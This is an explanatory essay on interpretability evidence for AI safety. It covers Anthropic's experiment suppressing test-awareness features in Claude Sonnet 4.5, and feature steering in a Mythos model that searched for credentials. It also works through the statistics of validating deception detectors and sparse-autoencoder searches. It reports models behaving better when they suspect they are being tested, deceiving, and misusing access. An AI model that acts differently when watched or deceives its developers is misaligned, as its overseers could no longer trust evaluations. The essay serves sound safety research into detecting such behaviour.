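Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, supports its claim with an intervention. The model often remarked that a scenario looked like a test, and Anthropic wanted to know whether this made it behave better. Anthropic chose ten SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream", and four directions made by subtracting the model's activations on paired prompts. In one pair, one prompt described a scenario as fictional and the other described it as real.

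On 100 scenarios that tempted the model to do something wrong, it normally did nothing wrong and mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time. Suppressing any of the 14 directions reduced these remarks, and the rate of bad behaviour rose to as much as 8% or 9%, though for most directions it was between 0% and 5%. Ten random features suppressed with the same strength produced no bad behaviour. On a separate set of scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero whichever direction Anthropic suppressed.

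The random features make this a much better test than steering alone, because they show that a strong disturbance isn't enough to cause the bad behaviour. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports Anthropic's conclusion that the model's recognition of tests influences some of its behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it. Even with a direction suppressed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios.

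The argument still relies partly on labels. The directions might combine awareness of tests with ethical behaviour, so that suppressing them weakens both. Anthropic can't rule this out, but considers it less likely because the paired prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour and the feature visualizations don't suggest that the features encode ethics. The prompts are fairly strong evidence, but the visualizations are weaker evidence if they show mainly top examples, as those in the Mythos card do, because a feature could respond to ethical language at lower activations. Measuring the ten features on matched descriptions of ethical and unethical conduct would be a simple check.

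The Mythos card also shows why testing a feature at one steering strength isn't enough. In a transcript where the model searched for passwords and other credentials, suppressing a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" made it use ordinary methods instead. Moderately increasing the same feature also reduced this behaviour, because the model refused more often. In some other scenarios, a moderate increase led to more bad behaviour, but at higher strengths the model mostly refused. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and the sense that it is wrong. It also found that the effects of individual features often changed during later training, so a steering result for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

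### How many deceptive cases are enough

A team that wants to treat an inactive component as evidence of honesty can measure its sensitivity on known cases of the model deceiving someone. If the true sensitivity is s, the chance that n independent cases all activate the component is sⁿ. For s = 0.95,

0.95⁵⁸ = 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048

A component with a sensitivity of 95% or less would activate on 59 cases in a row less than 5% of the time. If all 59 activate it, the team can say with 95% confidence that its sensitivity is above 95%. If the component misses one case, the team needs 93 cases in total to make the same claim.

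| Sensitivity to establish with 95% confidence | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and represent the deception the team is worried about. Running one prompt 59 times doesn't produce 59 independent cases. Suppose a team has six scenarios and runs each ten times, and the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.5. The 60 runs are then equivalent to about 60 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or 11, independent cases. If all 60 runs activate the component, the team can claim only that the component's sensitivity is above about 76%.

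The 59 cases also can't be ones the team used to choose the component or its threshold. Of 100 components with a sensitivity of exactly 95%, about five would detect all 59 by luck.

The test must also include honest cases, because a component that is always active would pass a test that used only deceptive ones. If the component stays inactive on 59 honest cases, its false alarm rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. A rate just below 5% may still be too high for monitoring. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, and a detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%, about 98% of its alarms will be false.

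Collecting the cases is the hardest part. Li and colleagues show that researchers can collect them for agents that invent results, because the researchers know that the file was missing. For a model that hides its aims from its developers, there may be no confirmed cases, and a team would have to rely on staged ones. The poor results for probes on unfamiliar kinds of lie suggest that passing a staged test would be limited evidence about real cases.

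### Finding no dangerous feature

A search that finds no dangerous component is reassuring only if it would have found one that was there. Templeton and colleagues thought that their features for Claude 3 Sonnet were probably orders of magnitude short of a complete set. About 65% of the features in their largest SAE were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, and all their features came from one layer in the middle of the model. They also found that an SAE has to be larger to have a separate feature for a rarer concept. An SAE is therefore especially likely to miss a dangerous behaviour that seldom appears in the training data.

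Later work has similar gaps. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the Mythos card, Anthropic trained the SAE for Mythos on a single layer about two thirds of the way through the model. *Section 4b* reports that Anthropic's search of the model's training records flagged only transcripts where a chosen feature reached the 99th percentile of its activation. The search found some problems, but it can't show how many it missed. Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would give an estimate.

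A team could measure a search's coverage by training copies of a model to misbehave in known ways and giving them to auditors who don't know what to look for. The same arithmetic applies, so the auditors would have to find 59 out of 59 independent planted behaviours to show that they find more than 95% of behaviours of that sort. Planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise by accident during training, in which case the result would overstate the coverage.
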